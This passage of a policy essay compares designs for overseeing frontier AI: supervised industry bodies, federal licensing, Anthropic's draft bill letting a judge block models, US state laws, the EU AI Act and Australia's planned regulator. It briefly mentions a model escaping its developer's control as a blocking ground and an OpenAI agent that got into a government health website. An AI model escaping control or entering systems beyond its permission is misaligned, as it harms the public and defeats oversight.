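| Design | Who could block a model | Effect on an industry-run gate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised SRO | A private body, under a government agency | Strengthens it, but lets the agency overrule it |
| Federal agency | The agency | Replaces it |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Leaves it in place without giving it legal force |
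| Licensed private verifiers | Nobody, unless a law requires their approval | Could undercut it by offering labs a choice |

In July Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would be modelled on FINRA and report to the SEC. The White House's draft order for a public-private regulator later stalled. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, points out that the SEC knows how to supervise such bodies but lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyber or biological attack. He would build the supervisor around CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office.

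His design tries to prevent capture by either side. Independent governors would outnumber industry ones by two or three, and a new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervisor could write its own. A levy on compute providers would fund the body, so a single lab couldn't threaten its budget.

The president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas relies on the private board for independence. The supervisor must still be able to reject the board's rules, and perhaps edit them, but Thomas would limit the subjects on which the supervisor can intervene and let courts settle disputes. That might help protect the board's rules, but it wouldn't stop an administration from using export controls again.

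A binding version needs an act of Congress. Thomas suggests that, in the meantime, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement between labs that is exempt from antitrust liability, and federal agencies could buy only from labs that follow approved standards. The exemption would solve part of the labs' legal problem, and labs that refused to follow the standards would lose federal sales, though that might not matter much to a lab with few government customers.

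The federal agency Dario Amodei proposes would avoid the oddity of giving public powers to a private body. It could also act before release. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) considers separate licences for the data centre, the training run and the release. Microsoft would need the data centre licence, and OpenAI would need the other two. Checking only at release could be too late, because someone might steal the model from a poorly protected data centre during training. But the agency would struggle to hire, because Thomas puts a good AI engineer's pay at about $1 million a year, which Congress is unlikely to offer civil servants.

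Anthropic's draft bill would give the government much less power than that. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a private draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. Large developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and admit outside evaluators, who would report imminent dangers to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Only that department could try to stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so.

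The judge could block a model only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. As described, this test would prevent a repeat of the Fable 5 order. But the government might find it very hard to meet before a release. Anthropic had struggled to establish whether its models' risks were high or low, and a judge would have less time.

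### Laws that apply whatever the labs agree

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. This would strengthen an industry gate if auditors used the industry's tests. A planned body like SAFA could help by setting qualifications for auditors. But an annual audit won't block a particular model. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on outside evaluation, so a federal law might weaken or remove the Illinois requirement before it takes effect.

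California's SB 813, as it stood in April 2026, would have created a state commission to license private verifiers. A lab that passed a verifier's checks would get some protection from lawsuits. Thomas objects that participation is voluntary and that AI companies would have no direct role in setting the standards. Verifiers competing for business would also have a reason to be lenient. SB 813 could therefore undercut a strict industry body, unless all verifiers had to apply that body's rules.

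The European Union's AI Act already imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, with stricter duties for the most capable models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

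The EU's AI Act takes the final decision about what may stay on the European market away from the industry, but it can also strengthen shared standards. Companies can follow a code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Those that reject the code, as Meta did in 2025, must still obey the law. However, the Commission can't recall model weights that have already been published.

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced plans for a frontier AI regulator and "significant penalties". Companies would have to keep their models secure, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and keep up with new standards. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no draft law, start date or definition of the companies covered yet.

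The Australian plan would strengthen the evaluators and replace voluntary incident reports with compulsory ones. It might also lead labs to tell each other less, because they may expect to be penalized for what they reveal. A parliamentary committee recommended limits on using a company's voluntary disclosures against it, but the announcement didn't include them.

### Does self-regulation delay laws or prepare them?

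Tom Wheeler, the former communications regulator, warns that a process limited to companies gives governments "cover to appear to be doing something". Some evidence supports him. The White House told the AI labs to find a consensus among themselves before the government became involved. The DNA companies agreed to screen orders in 2009, but federal policy did not back them with approved suppliers until 17 years later. Firms that hope to delay a law also have reason to do only enough to delay it, as economic models of regulatory threats predict.

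But lawmakers can also copy private rules. Congress built the Maloney Act on brokers' existing practice, and later required brokers to join an association that had started as voluntary. Large AI labs were publishing safety frameworks before California required them to. Most of Australia's proposed duties cover things that at least some labs already do or have promised to do.

Both claims can be true, because private rules mainly affect what a law contains, while accidents often determine when it passes. The first federal securities laws followed a stock market crash. The Australian government announced its plan on the day it published recommendations from a review of how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. Nobody can know how soon either government would have acted if industry had never tried to police itself.

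Within six weeks of the labs signing the White House Accord in September, Australia had announced its plan and Anthropic had taken a draft bill to Congress. This continued interest in legislation is evidence against the claim that voluntary schemes mostly delay laws, but it is weak because the Accord doesn't bind Australia and Congress still hadn't passed a frontier AI law by late November.
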